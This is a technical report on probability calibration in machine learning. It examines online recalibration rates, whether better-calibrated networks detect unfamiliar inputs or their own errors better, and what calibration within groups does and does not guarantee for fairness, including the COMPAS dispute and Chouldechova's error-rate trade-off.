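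| Method | Rounds needed, up to a constant | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov and Ermon | 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| *Faster Recalibration* | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Hu and colleagues | 1/ε³ | 8 times as many |

For ε = 0.1, these powers are 100 million, 10,000 and 1,000, although the constants could change the actual numbers a good deal.

Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on 1/ε³ by more than a constant factor. In their hard case, the raw forecasts cycle through about 1/ε different values and always match the true probabilities. The best strategy is to repeat them, but chance alone makes the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts. It takes about 1/ε² outcomes per value for this difference to fall to ε, or about 1/ε³ outcomes in total. Changing the forecasts enough to offset the difference would add too much to the loss.

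The recalibration method was tested on a network that tells cats from dogs, using 200,000 rounds of repeated CIFAR-10 test images. In the second half of the run, each label had a 20% chance of being flipped. Over the whole run, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.154 to 0.012 and slightly improved the squared loss. But only 78.6% of the answers based on the recalibrated probabilities were right, compared with about 82% for the original network, as estimated from its 89.6% accuracy on clean labels. A guarantee about squared loss therefore doesn't protect accuracy.

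### Calibrated confidence without a warning

In the test with flipped labels, the photographs stayed the same, so a detector that used only the photographs could not have detected the change in labels. Recalibration still worked because the labels showed that the old probabilities were wrong.

In the earlier example, animals and bicycles both had a confidence of 0.95. Kuleshov and Ermon's method would use the true labels to move that figure towards the accurate 0.81, but it would still give both the same confidence.

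The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole sequence. After 10,000 well-calibrated predictions on animals, 100 confident mistakes on bicycles would add at most about 0.01 to the calibration error. The method could therefore meet its target while being badly wrong just after new inputs appear, when a warning would be most useful.

Two papers that Karandikar and colleagues cite on OOD detection, one by Kuleshov and Ermon and the other by Shao and colleagues, show how to get reliable confidence on changed inputs when labels are available. Neither paper directly measures how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The closest substitute is Shao and colleagues' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, which sometimes fell as calibration improved.

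## Do better calibrated networks detect unfamiliar inputs better?

A well-calibrated network can be a good or a bad detector, but networks with a lower expected calibration error (ECE) might still tend to detect unfamiliar inputs better. Some researchers have tested this by changing how they train or correct a network and measuring calibration and detection before and after. Others have compared many trained networks. When a new training method improves both, the better calibration may not have caused the better detection, because the method can affect each separately.

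### Methods that improve both

An early example is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions. For an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, the target probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns to be less certain. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) reported in *On Mixup Training* that mixup improved calibration and made networks less overconfident on unfamiliar images and random noise.

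During training, logit normalization divides the logits by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and by a constant τ before the softmax. With τ = 0.5, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.63, and so do logits of 4, 2 and 0. The network can therefore no longer reduce its loss just by scaling up all its logits, which is how ordinary training drives confidence up.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that this method squeezes the network's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the logits, into a few dimensions. Their version divides the logits by a different quantity, the average distance from an image's features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. They report that it lowers ECE and improves detection. With plain softmax confidence as the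 score, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave these results:

| Training | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 76.0% | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| Logit normalization | 74.6% | 91.5% | 31.3% |
| Extended version | 76.9% | 93.2% | 27.7% |

The gain was large for images very different from ImageNet and small for similar (near-OOD) ones. On one of the two near-OOD collections, the extended version did slightly worse than ordinary training.

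Better calibration can't explain all of this improvement. Ding and colleagues also tested a detector that ignores confidence and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the most similar training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the new training raised this detector's AUROC from 92.7% to 97.8% and that of softmax confidence from 91.5% to 98.3%. The distance-based detector's gain must therefore come from changes in the features, and those changes probably helped the softmax detector too.

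Methods that adjust only the outputs of a trained network offer a cleaner test because they leave the features unchanged. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, build on the fact that temperature scaling with T above 1 brings all the logits for an image closer together. They call this homogenization and prove that it never raises confidence. Their method replaces division by T with a more flexible function, whose slope they limit so that no two logits can move further apart.

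In their abstract, they report better calibration and detection than temperature scaling. In their introduction, they say more cautiously that the flexible function improves calibration and the limit on its slope preserves detection. This limit would hardly be needed if better calibration automatically improved detection. Lowering confidence isn't enough to improve detection either, because confidence on familiar images falls too.

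Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report gains in both, but their method targets refinement as well as calibration, so their result doesn't isolate calibration's effect.

### Penalizing calibration error directly

Another approach is to add a penalty for calibration error to the training loss and vary its weight. Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, did this for a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, with resized Tiny ImageNet pictures as the unfamiliar images. In its basic form, the penalty over n predictions is

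√( Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − pᵢ)(aⱼ − pⱼ) κ(pᵢ, pⱼ) ) / n

where pᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and aᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function κ is 1 when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart, so it does the work of the bins in ECE. If two predictions both have a confidence of 0.8 and only one is right, the penalty is 0.3, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. If there are five such predictions and four are right, the penalty is 0.

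Huang and colleagues used a weighted version of this penalty on an ordinary network and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian network learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions of 20 networks drawn from those ranges. The researchers chose the penalty's strength to give the lowest ECE without reducing accuracy by more than 1.5%. The penalty cut ECE by more than 20% for the ordinary network and by 50% for the Bayesian one.

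To measure detection, they used the best accuracy that any rule based on confidence could achieve when half the images are unfamiliar:

detection probability = ½ × (1 + V)

V is half the total difference between the distributions of confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose 10% of familiar images get low confidence, 30% medium and 60% high, and the shares for unfamiliar images are 50%, 30% and 20%. Then V is ½ × (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the detection probability is 0.7. This probability would be 0.5 if the two distributions were identical and 1 if they did not overlap.

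Detection did not necessarily improve as ECE fell, and this was clearest for the Bayesian network. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty deals only with familiar images. They show the detection results only in charts, so small changes are hard to judge.

Further training on outliers, as in outlier exposure, did improve detection, raising the detection probability to nearly 1 for every type of network. But the 6,000 outliers came from the same collection as the unfamiliar test images, so the test was easier than one with new kinds of images. The extra training could also damage calibration on familiar images.

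Huang and colleagues therefore added a small second network that rejects inputs whose confidence is likely to be inaccurate. With this selector, the Bayesian network trained with both the calibration penalty and outliers had better accuracy, calibration and detection than the one trained with outliers but no penalty. But this held only when the system gave answers for fewer than about half of the familiar images.

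*Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang's doctoral thesis, includes the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence. It adds tests with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using resized LSUN scenes as the unfamiliar images. The calibration penalty again lowered ECE with little effect on accuracy, and outlier training again improved detection but made performance on familiar images somewhat worse. The combined method had to reject only about 30% of familiar images to reach roughly 99% accuracy, an ECE below 1% and nearly perfect detection.

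### Fifty-six networks with the same architecture

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but in different ways. It tests each with 21 detectors on eight collections of unfamiliar images, ranging from photographs of related objects to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. Because the architecture and training images are fixed, differences between the networks come mainly from the training method. Some examples, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and collections:

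| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of each image) | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| Mild adversarial training | 73.8% | 1.2% | 87.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 13.3% | 70.6% |
| Random, untrained filters in some layers | 74.9% | 2.9% | 79.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| TorchVision 2 (combines several recent techniques) | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

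Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. The mild version produced the lowest ECE of all 56 networks, but the network trained with the original recipe detected unfamiliar inputs better. The network with random filters was also slightly better calibrated than the original, but its mean AUROC was nine points lower.

Mixup made calibration much worse here, in contrast to the 2019 results. Mixup lowers confidence, which helps a network that is too confident, but the original ResNet-50 was already fairly well calibrated, so mixup probably made it underconfident.

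*One Model, Many Behaviors* reports an overall rank correlation of −0.17 between ECE and AUROC, so better calibrated networks were slightly better detectors. It calls this a "misleading artifact" because the link comes almost entirely from adversarial training, where the correlation was −0.33, compared with −0.09 to 0 for the other main groups of training methods. Strong adversarial training also reduces accuracy, which could worsen calibration and detection together.

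These correlations probably understate the link, though, because each combination of network, detector and type of unfamiliar image counts as a separate result. In the study's analysis, differences between networks explain only 9.7% of the variation in AUROC, while the type of unfamiliar image explains 34%. Even a perfect predictor of each network's average AUROC would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.31 (the square root of 0.097) with the individual results.

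Averaging each network's results first removes most of this noise. The study's supplement lists each network's ECE and mean AUROC, and the rank correlation between them is −0.56. The study does not report this correlation. It and the figures in the next paragraph are new calculations from the supplement's table.

The link disappears among the better calibrated networks. For the 38 networks with an ECE below 5%, the average AUROC is 87.3%, and the correlation between ECE and AUROC is 0.11, meaning that detection is slightly better at higher ECE. The other 18 networks, all with an ECE above 6%, have an average AUROC of 80.7%. In this study, a very high ECE was therefore a sign of poorer detection, but a low ECE did not help to pick the best detectors.

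Poor calibration can be a warning sign of poor detection without causing it. The TorchVision 2 network, for example, had an ECE of 41.3% and was wrong on 19.1% of familiar images. Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can account for at most 19.1 points of the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Temperature scaling with T below 1 could correct much of this, but it divides every logit by the same number, so it wouldn't change how images rank by their largest logit.

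That ranking was poor. With the largest logit as the score and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 77.5% for TorchVision 2 and 30.6% for the original recipe. It was 57.7% for mixup and 70.9% for CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and blends the labels. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with label smoothing. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. They also lower confidence, which would explain why poor calibration and poor detection often occur together.

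Accuracy was not a reliable guide to detection either. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, then declined slightly. But Li and colleagues found that higher accuracy generally went with better detection across 54 models that differed in architecture and pretraining, although results varied more among the most accurate models. Differences in architecture and pretraining data may explain why the two studies disagree.

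### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Calibration might seem more likely to help with failure prediction than with OOD detection. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested training methods that earlier papers had recommended for calibration. Besides mixup and label smoothing, these included:

- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently
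- CS-KD, which encourages similar probabilities for images of the same class
- an L1 penalty on the size of the logits

Their results for failure prediction, as AUROC in per cent, include:

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.1 |
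| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 85.0 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 82.7 |

Ordinary training did best in every row. Label smoothing was especially harmful on CIFAR-10, where it lowered AUROC by six to nine points.

When the threshold was set to accept 95% of right answers, mixup let through a smaller share of wrong answers than ordinary training in all five rows. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the share fell from 45.0% to 41.2%. Mixup still lowered that network's AUROC because the wrong answers that passed ranked higher among the right ones. Mixup might therefore help a user who rejects only the least confident answers, but not one who needs a stricter threshold.

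Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, while making the confidence of right and wrong answers overlap more. For example, suppose a network answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and uses only two levels of confidence:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.99: 80 right, 4 wrong | 0.92: 80 right, 7 wrong |
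| Lower confidence | 0.90: 10 right, 6 wrong | 0.80: 10 right, 3 wrong |
| ECE | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| AUROC for failure prediction | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Calibration is now almost perfect, but seven of the ten mistakes have the higher confidence, up from four. The network has lowered its confidence mainly on answers that were right, which brings its average confidence closer to its accuracy but doesn't help a user find the mistakes.

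Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that many OOD detection methods, including ODIN, energy, outlier exposure and logit normalization, fail to help with failure prediction or make it worse. They explain that such methods make the network underconfident about familiar images that it classifies correctly, which brings these images closer in confidence to the ones it misclassifies.

A detector can also be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but useless for telling a network's right answers from its wrong ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, GRAM, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's intermediate layers, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 50%, which is no better than chance. It still detected unfamiliar images, and did so about equally well whether the familiar images used for comparison had been classified correctly or incorrectly. Softmax confidence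 did much worse when the familiar images had been misclassified.

The two tasks don't always conflict. Zhu and colleagues also used a training method that finds flat minima, which are sets of weights where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They report that this improved calibration, failure prediction and OOD detection. As with extended logit normalization, the training method may have improved each separately.

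### Uncertainty about the label and about the source

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of training method, because a network can be confident in a label wherever the input comes from. They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell cars from trucks, and so never had to learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog. When they gave it photographs of dogs, it confidently classified many as trucks, and its confidence on dogs overlapped almost entirely with its confidence on real trucks. No confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks, with or without recalibration.

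The problem also affects larger networks. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models, including ResNets, transformers and models pretrained on very large collections, with ImageNet as the familiar images. FPR95 for softmax confidence was 66.5%, averaged over these models and three collections of unfamiliar images. It was also above 60% for the largest logit, the energy and the entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread).

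To test whether the models' features contained enough information to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both, whereas ordinary detectors get no unfamiliar examples. Even with features from the largest model, the AUROC was more than five points short of perfect for images similar to ImageNet. A more flexible classifier might separate the same features better, so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong. Existing detectors did worse than the linear classifier, so they left much of the useful information in the features unused.

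These experiments show that confidence is an unreliable sign of where an input came from, but not that it is useless. *One Model, Many Behaviors* tested whether detectors merely pick out images that are hard to classify. For the network trained with the original recipe, all 21 detectors did better than chance at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. Their scores therefore contained some information about an image's source beyond whether the network had classified it correctly.

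### Do errors matter more than the source?

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, question the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue that calibration, OOD detection and failure prediction usually share the practical purpose of catching a classifier's mistakes. They therefore recommend that researchers test all confidence scores on the same task and include every important source of error, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

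The choice of goal matters most under covariate shift. Suppose the animal network receives 700 photographs taken by day, 200 taken at night and 100 of bicycles, and correctly classifies 630 of the day photographs and 160 of the night ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept all the day photographs, including the 70 misclassified ones, and reject everything else, including the 160 night photographs classified correctly. A perfect failure detector would accept only the 790 photographs that the network classifies correctly.

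Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the detectors also accepted about 95% of the SNLI pairs, so they hardly distinguished the two collections. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may answer many of its pairs correctly. Accepting those pairs would count as a failure of OOD detection, even though it would suit someone who only wants correct answers.

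Li and colleagues also distinguish between detecting shifted inputs and handling them well. In one of their tests, outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar classes but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten per cent. They suggest that users of these methods should decide which goal they want.

Focusing on errors doesn't solve the problem of the dogs that the network called trucks, because confidence still doesn't reveal those errors. The source of an input can also matter in itself. A hospital may want to know that a scan shows a condition its classifier never learned, so that specialists can study it and add it to the training data. For catching errors, though, Jaeger and colleagues found that the simplest score, plain softmax confidence, performed best overall across the kinds of failure they tested.

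## What does calibration within groups guarantee about fairness?

Karandikar and colleagues' other claim was that calibration helps to make models fairer. The relevant kind is calibration within groups. Write s for a person's score, A for their group, and Y = 1 if they have the property that the score predicts. The criterion then requires

P(Y = 1 | s = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

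A weaker condition, sufficiency, requires only

P(Y = 1 | s = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | s = r).

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, but that frequency needn't equal the score. If, in every group, 60% of the people who scored 0.7 on a disease test were ill, the test could satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated.

Calibration within groups has several names. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call it "sufficiency", while Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, call it "between-group calibration". Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call it calibration and show that it is a weak requirement, since a score equal to one minus the true risk satisfies it despite ranking people in reverse order of risk.

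### How a pooled figure hides a group

Calibration within groups implies overall calibration, as Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a network makes 1,000 diagnoses with a confidence of 0.9:

| | People | Right diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 740 | 92.5% |
| Group B | 200 | 160 | 80% |
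| Together | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The pooled ECE is 0, yet the network is overconfident by ten points for group B and underconfident by 2.5 points for group A. The two errors cancel because each amounts to 20 people. Pooling can hide a larger error when the group is smaller. For example, the pooled accuracy would still be 90% if the network were right about 890 of 980 people in group A and only 10 of 20 in group B.

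Ordinary temperature scaling can't help here, because the best T for the pooled data is already 1. Brahmbhatt and colleagues instead fit a separate temperature for each group. With two possible diagnoses, a T of 0.87 raises the confidence for group A to 0.925, and a T of 1.58 lowers it to 0.80 for group B. The network is then calibrated within both groups, but its diagnoses haven't changed, so it still misdiagnoses 20% of group B and 7.5% of group A.

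US courts use a tool called COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. These scores aren't probabilities, so only sufficiency applies to them. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) cites research showing that about the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended at each score. But in data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that more than 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with less than 50% of women. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. So COMPAS comes close to sufficiency for race but not for sex, and a claim that a score is "calibrated within groups" means little unless it specifies the groups.

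### Why a decision-maker would want it

The main argument for calibration within groups is that someone who sees a calibrated score has no reason to interpret it differently for different groups. In the disease test at the start of this report, a score of 0.7 meant an 80% chance of illness in group 1 but only 60% in group 2, so a doctor who wants to treat people with at least a 65% chance of illness would have to look up each patient's group. If the test gave these patients scores of 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the doctor could apply one threshold to everyone.

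Pleiss and colleagues worry that a risk score that isn't calibrated within groups would give judges an incentive to take race into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence of something similar with sex, where some judges mentally discount women's risk scores. Wisconsin deals with the problem more consistently by using separate risk tools for men and women.

### How a calibrated lender can still discriminate

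Calibration within groups doesn't require a score to use all the relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their postal area and ignores everything else about them. To see what this can do, suppose 1,200 people apply for loans, and their risk of default depends only on whether their income is steady:

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Default rate |
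|---|---|---|---|
| North, steady income | 400 | 80 | 10% |
| North, irregular income | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| South, steady income | 40 | 200 | 10% |
| South, irregular income | 60 | 300 | 40% |

The bank lends to anyone whose estimated risk is at most 20%. If it uses income, it gives each applicant a score of 0.10 or 0.40. If it uses only the neighbourhood, everyone in the north gets 0.16 and everyone in the south gets 0.28. Each score is the true default rate for both groups in that area. Liu and colleagues point out that a group's average is also a calibrated score, which here would be 0.18 for everyone in group A and 0.26 for everyone in group B.

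| Score based on | Loans to A | Loans to B | Total defaults | Steady earners refused, A | Steady earners refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 440 | 280 | 72 | 0 of 440 | 0 of 280 |
| Neighbourhood | 500 | 100 | 96 | 40 of 440 | 200 of 280 |
| Group | 600 | 0 | 108 | 0 of 440 | 280 of 280 |

All three scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups, so an audit that checked only calibration would pass them all. But the neighbourhood score excludes 71% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and 9% of those in group A, and the group score excludes everyone in group B.

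Corbett-Davies and Goel compare the neighbourhood score to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain areas. The score also hurts the bank, which would make 120 more loans and have 24 fewer defaults if it used income. They add that an inexperienced designer can cause the same harm by mistakenly leaving out an important feature. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue for judging such systems by their consequences, such as who gets a loan and who repays it, instead of by formal criteria.

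### When the labels are biased

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, which may differ from the outcomes that matter. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups sell drugs, but the police arrest five of the sellers in group A and ten in group B. A model that gives everyone in group A a score of 0.05 and everyone in group B a score of 0.10 is calibrated within both groups as a predictor of arrest. As a measure of who sells drugs, it makes group B look twice as risky as group A even though both groups sell at the same rate, and more arrest data of the same kind would not correct this.

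Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. It is worse for some outcomes than others. They cite evidence that arrests for violent crime may be much less racially biased than arrests for drug offences. In lending, a missed loan payment is exactly what the lender wants to predict. Past decisions can also hide outcomes, since a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

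Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a calibrated classifier can still preserve a bias that is already in the data. Brahmbhatt and colleagues accept this. They call a model fair if, within each group, it predicts each outcome as often as that outcome occurs, and they prove that calibration within groups is enough for this if the model samples its answers according to its probabilities. In their example, 20% of the women and 70% of the men in the data are doctors and the rest are nurses. A fair model reproduces those figures, so their definition only rules out making the disparity worse.

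### Is it at least necessary?

Even if calibration within groups isn't enough for fairness, it could still be necessary. Hedden argues that it is the only one of eleven statistical criteria in the literature that might be. To argue this, he imagines that each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts how each coin will land from its label.

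Each person in two rooms has a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels predict, half the people in each room get heads. But predicting heads for every label above 0.5 gives false-positive rates of 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and false-negative rates of 10% and 40% respectively. The case violates every criterion on Hedden's list except calibration within groups. Since nobody could make better predictions or treat the rooms more impartially, Hedden concludes that the other ten criteria can't be necessary for fairness.

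This argument rules out the rival criteria but does not show that calibration is necessary. Hedden's positive case for calibration is that a score should have the same evidential value in every group, and he grants that this may support only the sufficiency criterion. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness, which may depend on how an algorithm works internally.

We might also require the algorithm to ignore group membership, but this can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%, a calibrated score would have to depend on the room. Hedden would then give up the requirement to ignore groups rather than calibration. The COMPAS scores for women suggest that this choice also arises in practice.

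Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label can come from tossing that coin many times, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from data about other people. They argue that people have some claim to be treated as individuals, so predictions based on others may have to meet extra conditions to be fair. They are right that one fair case with coins doesn't settle what fairness requires elsewhere. However, Hedden also considers an algorithm that predicts loan defaults or reoffending, with people assigned to the two rooms at random. That algorithm could rely on data about other people and still seems fair to both rooms. But this version omits the fact that race and sex, unlike the rooms, affect people's lives and the data about them.

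The philosopher Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, attacks the positive case instead. Everyone belongs to many groups, and calibration within some of them doesn't settle what a particular person's score means. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups all have a risk score of 8 out of 10, but the outcome occurs at different rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
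| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since each of those groups averages 80%. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her risk is 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu argues that anyone who takes calibration by race to fix the meaning of Emily's score has assumed an answer to it. Calibration within every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a group. (Calibration for many groups, short of all of them, is the subject of a later section.)

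Hu's objection seems right about individuals, but it leaves a more modest case for calibration within groups. A judge who knows only a defendant's race and score has no reason to adjust a score that is calibrated by race. Learning the defendant's sex as well may give the judge a reason to adjust it. Hu allows that calibration might be justified in some other way.

Others doubt that every violation of calibration within groups is unfair. Hu discusses an example by Benjamin Eva in which an insurer overestimates the risk of older drivers at one score and underestimates it at another, so that the errors offset each other. Eva considers this fair to older drivers overall, but Hu thinks that is little comfort to those whose risk the insurer overestimates. Loi and Heitz argue that a violation of sufficiency can amount to discrimination in one use of a score and not in another, depending on how it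 affects people's interests. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points to hiring without algorithms, where we don't usually think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

### Why ordinary training tends to produce it

Liu and colleagues show that a model can come close to calibration within groups without anyone aiming for it. Return to the 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.9. If the network could tell the groups apart, changing its confidence to 0.925 for group A and 0.80 for group B would reduce its average squared error by

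0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.0025

Any miscalibration within a group that the model can recognise is therefore an opportunity to lower the loss, and training works by lowering the loss. Liu and colleagues define the calibration gap as the average difference between a person's score and the true frequency among people with the same score in the same group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. For squared error, they prove that

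calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(L − L*)

where L is the model's expected loss on new people, and L* is the loss of the best possible score that uses all the available features plus group membership. If nothing else is known about these patients, L − L* is 0.0025 and the bound is 0.20, well above the actual gap. A similar bound holds for cross-entropy, and both also limit violations of sufficiency.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the bound is 2 × √((L − L*) / p). With the same excess loss of 0.0025 and a group of 1%, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out any possible calibration gap. Liu and colleagues also prove that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case, where a hundred times as much training data reduces the excess loss by a factor of a hundred but the calibration gap only by a factor of ten.

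The excess loss is small only if the model is flexible enough, it has enough training data, and its features largely reveal people's groups (unless group membership adds nothing to the prediction). The last condition can fail when a score leaves out sex. In Broward County, women reoffended less often than men with similar criminal histories, so such a score tends to overstate women's risk. The bound also concerns loss on new people, so a low training loss, like that of Guo and colleagues' overconfident networks, is not evidence of calibration within groups. L* is generally unknown, so nobody can use the bound to certify a particular model.

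The tendency was fairly strong in experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a simple model, logistic regression, to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided the scores into ten ranges and compared how often people in each group had high incomes within each range. The confidence intervals for men and women overlapped in every range, even when the model was not given gender, and the results for race were similar. Overlap is weaker evidence for small groups because their intervals are wide. More training data reduced violations of sufficiency. It did not reduce the score differences between groups among people with the same outcome, which relate to equalized odds.

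The bound gives no protection against the lender who uses only neighbourhoods. L* is the lowest loss achievable with the features the lender chose. The neighbourhood score achieves that loss, so the excess loss and calibration gap are zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration within groups is an appropriate standard of fairness only where we would expect ordinary machine learning, given enough data, to be fair anyway.

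## Why can a calibrated score not also equalise error rates?

Even where calibration within groups is a sensible standard, it usually conflicts with equalized odds, which requires equal false-positive and false-negative rates. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool from the previous section. In 2016 a news organisation compared the scores of defendants in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats every score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. Its counts give these rates:

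| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| False-positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False-negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Higher-risk ratings that were right | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed out that a higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, so it meant much the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica replied that this suits the tool's customers, who are mainly judges, but that a defendant wrongly labelled a future criminal would see it very differently.

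*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset behind these figures had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the last row of the table, but it hardly changes the error rates at the centre of the dispute.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the disagreement with one equation, which links a group's base rate (p) to its false-positive rate (FPR), false-negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right.

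In a group of N people, pN have the property. The model finds pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every positive prediction that is right, (1 − PPV) / PPV are wrong, so multiplying by this ratio gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people without the property gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Suppose a disease test has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people:

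| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 400 |
| Ill and flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Healthy and flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Healthy | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The test makes equally reliable predictions in both groups and misses the same share of ill people in each. But a healthy person is four times as likely to get a false alarm in the group with more illness. Lowering that group's FPR to 4.4% without changing the PPV would mean missing 82.5% of its ill people instead of 30%.

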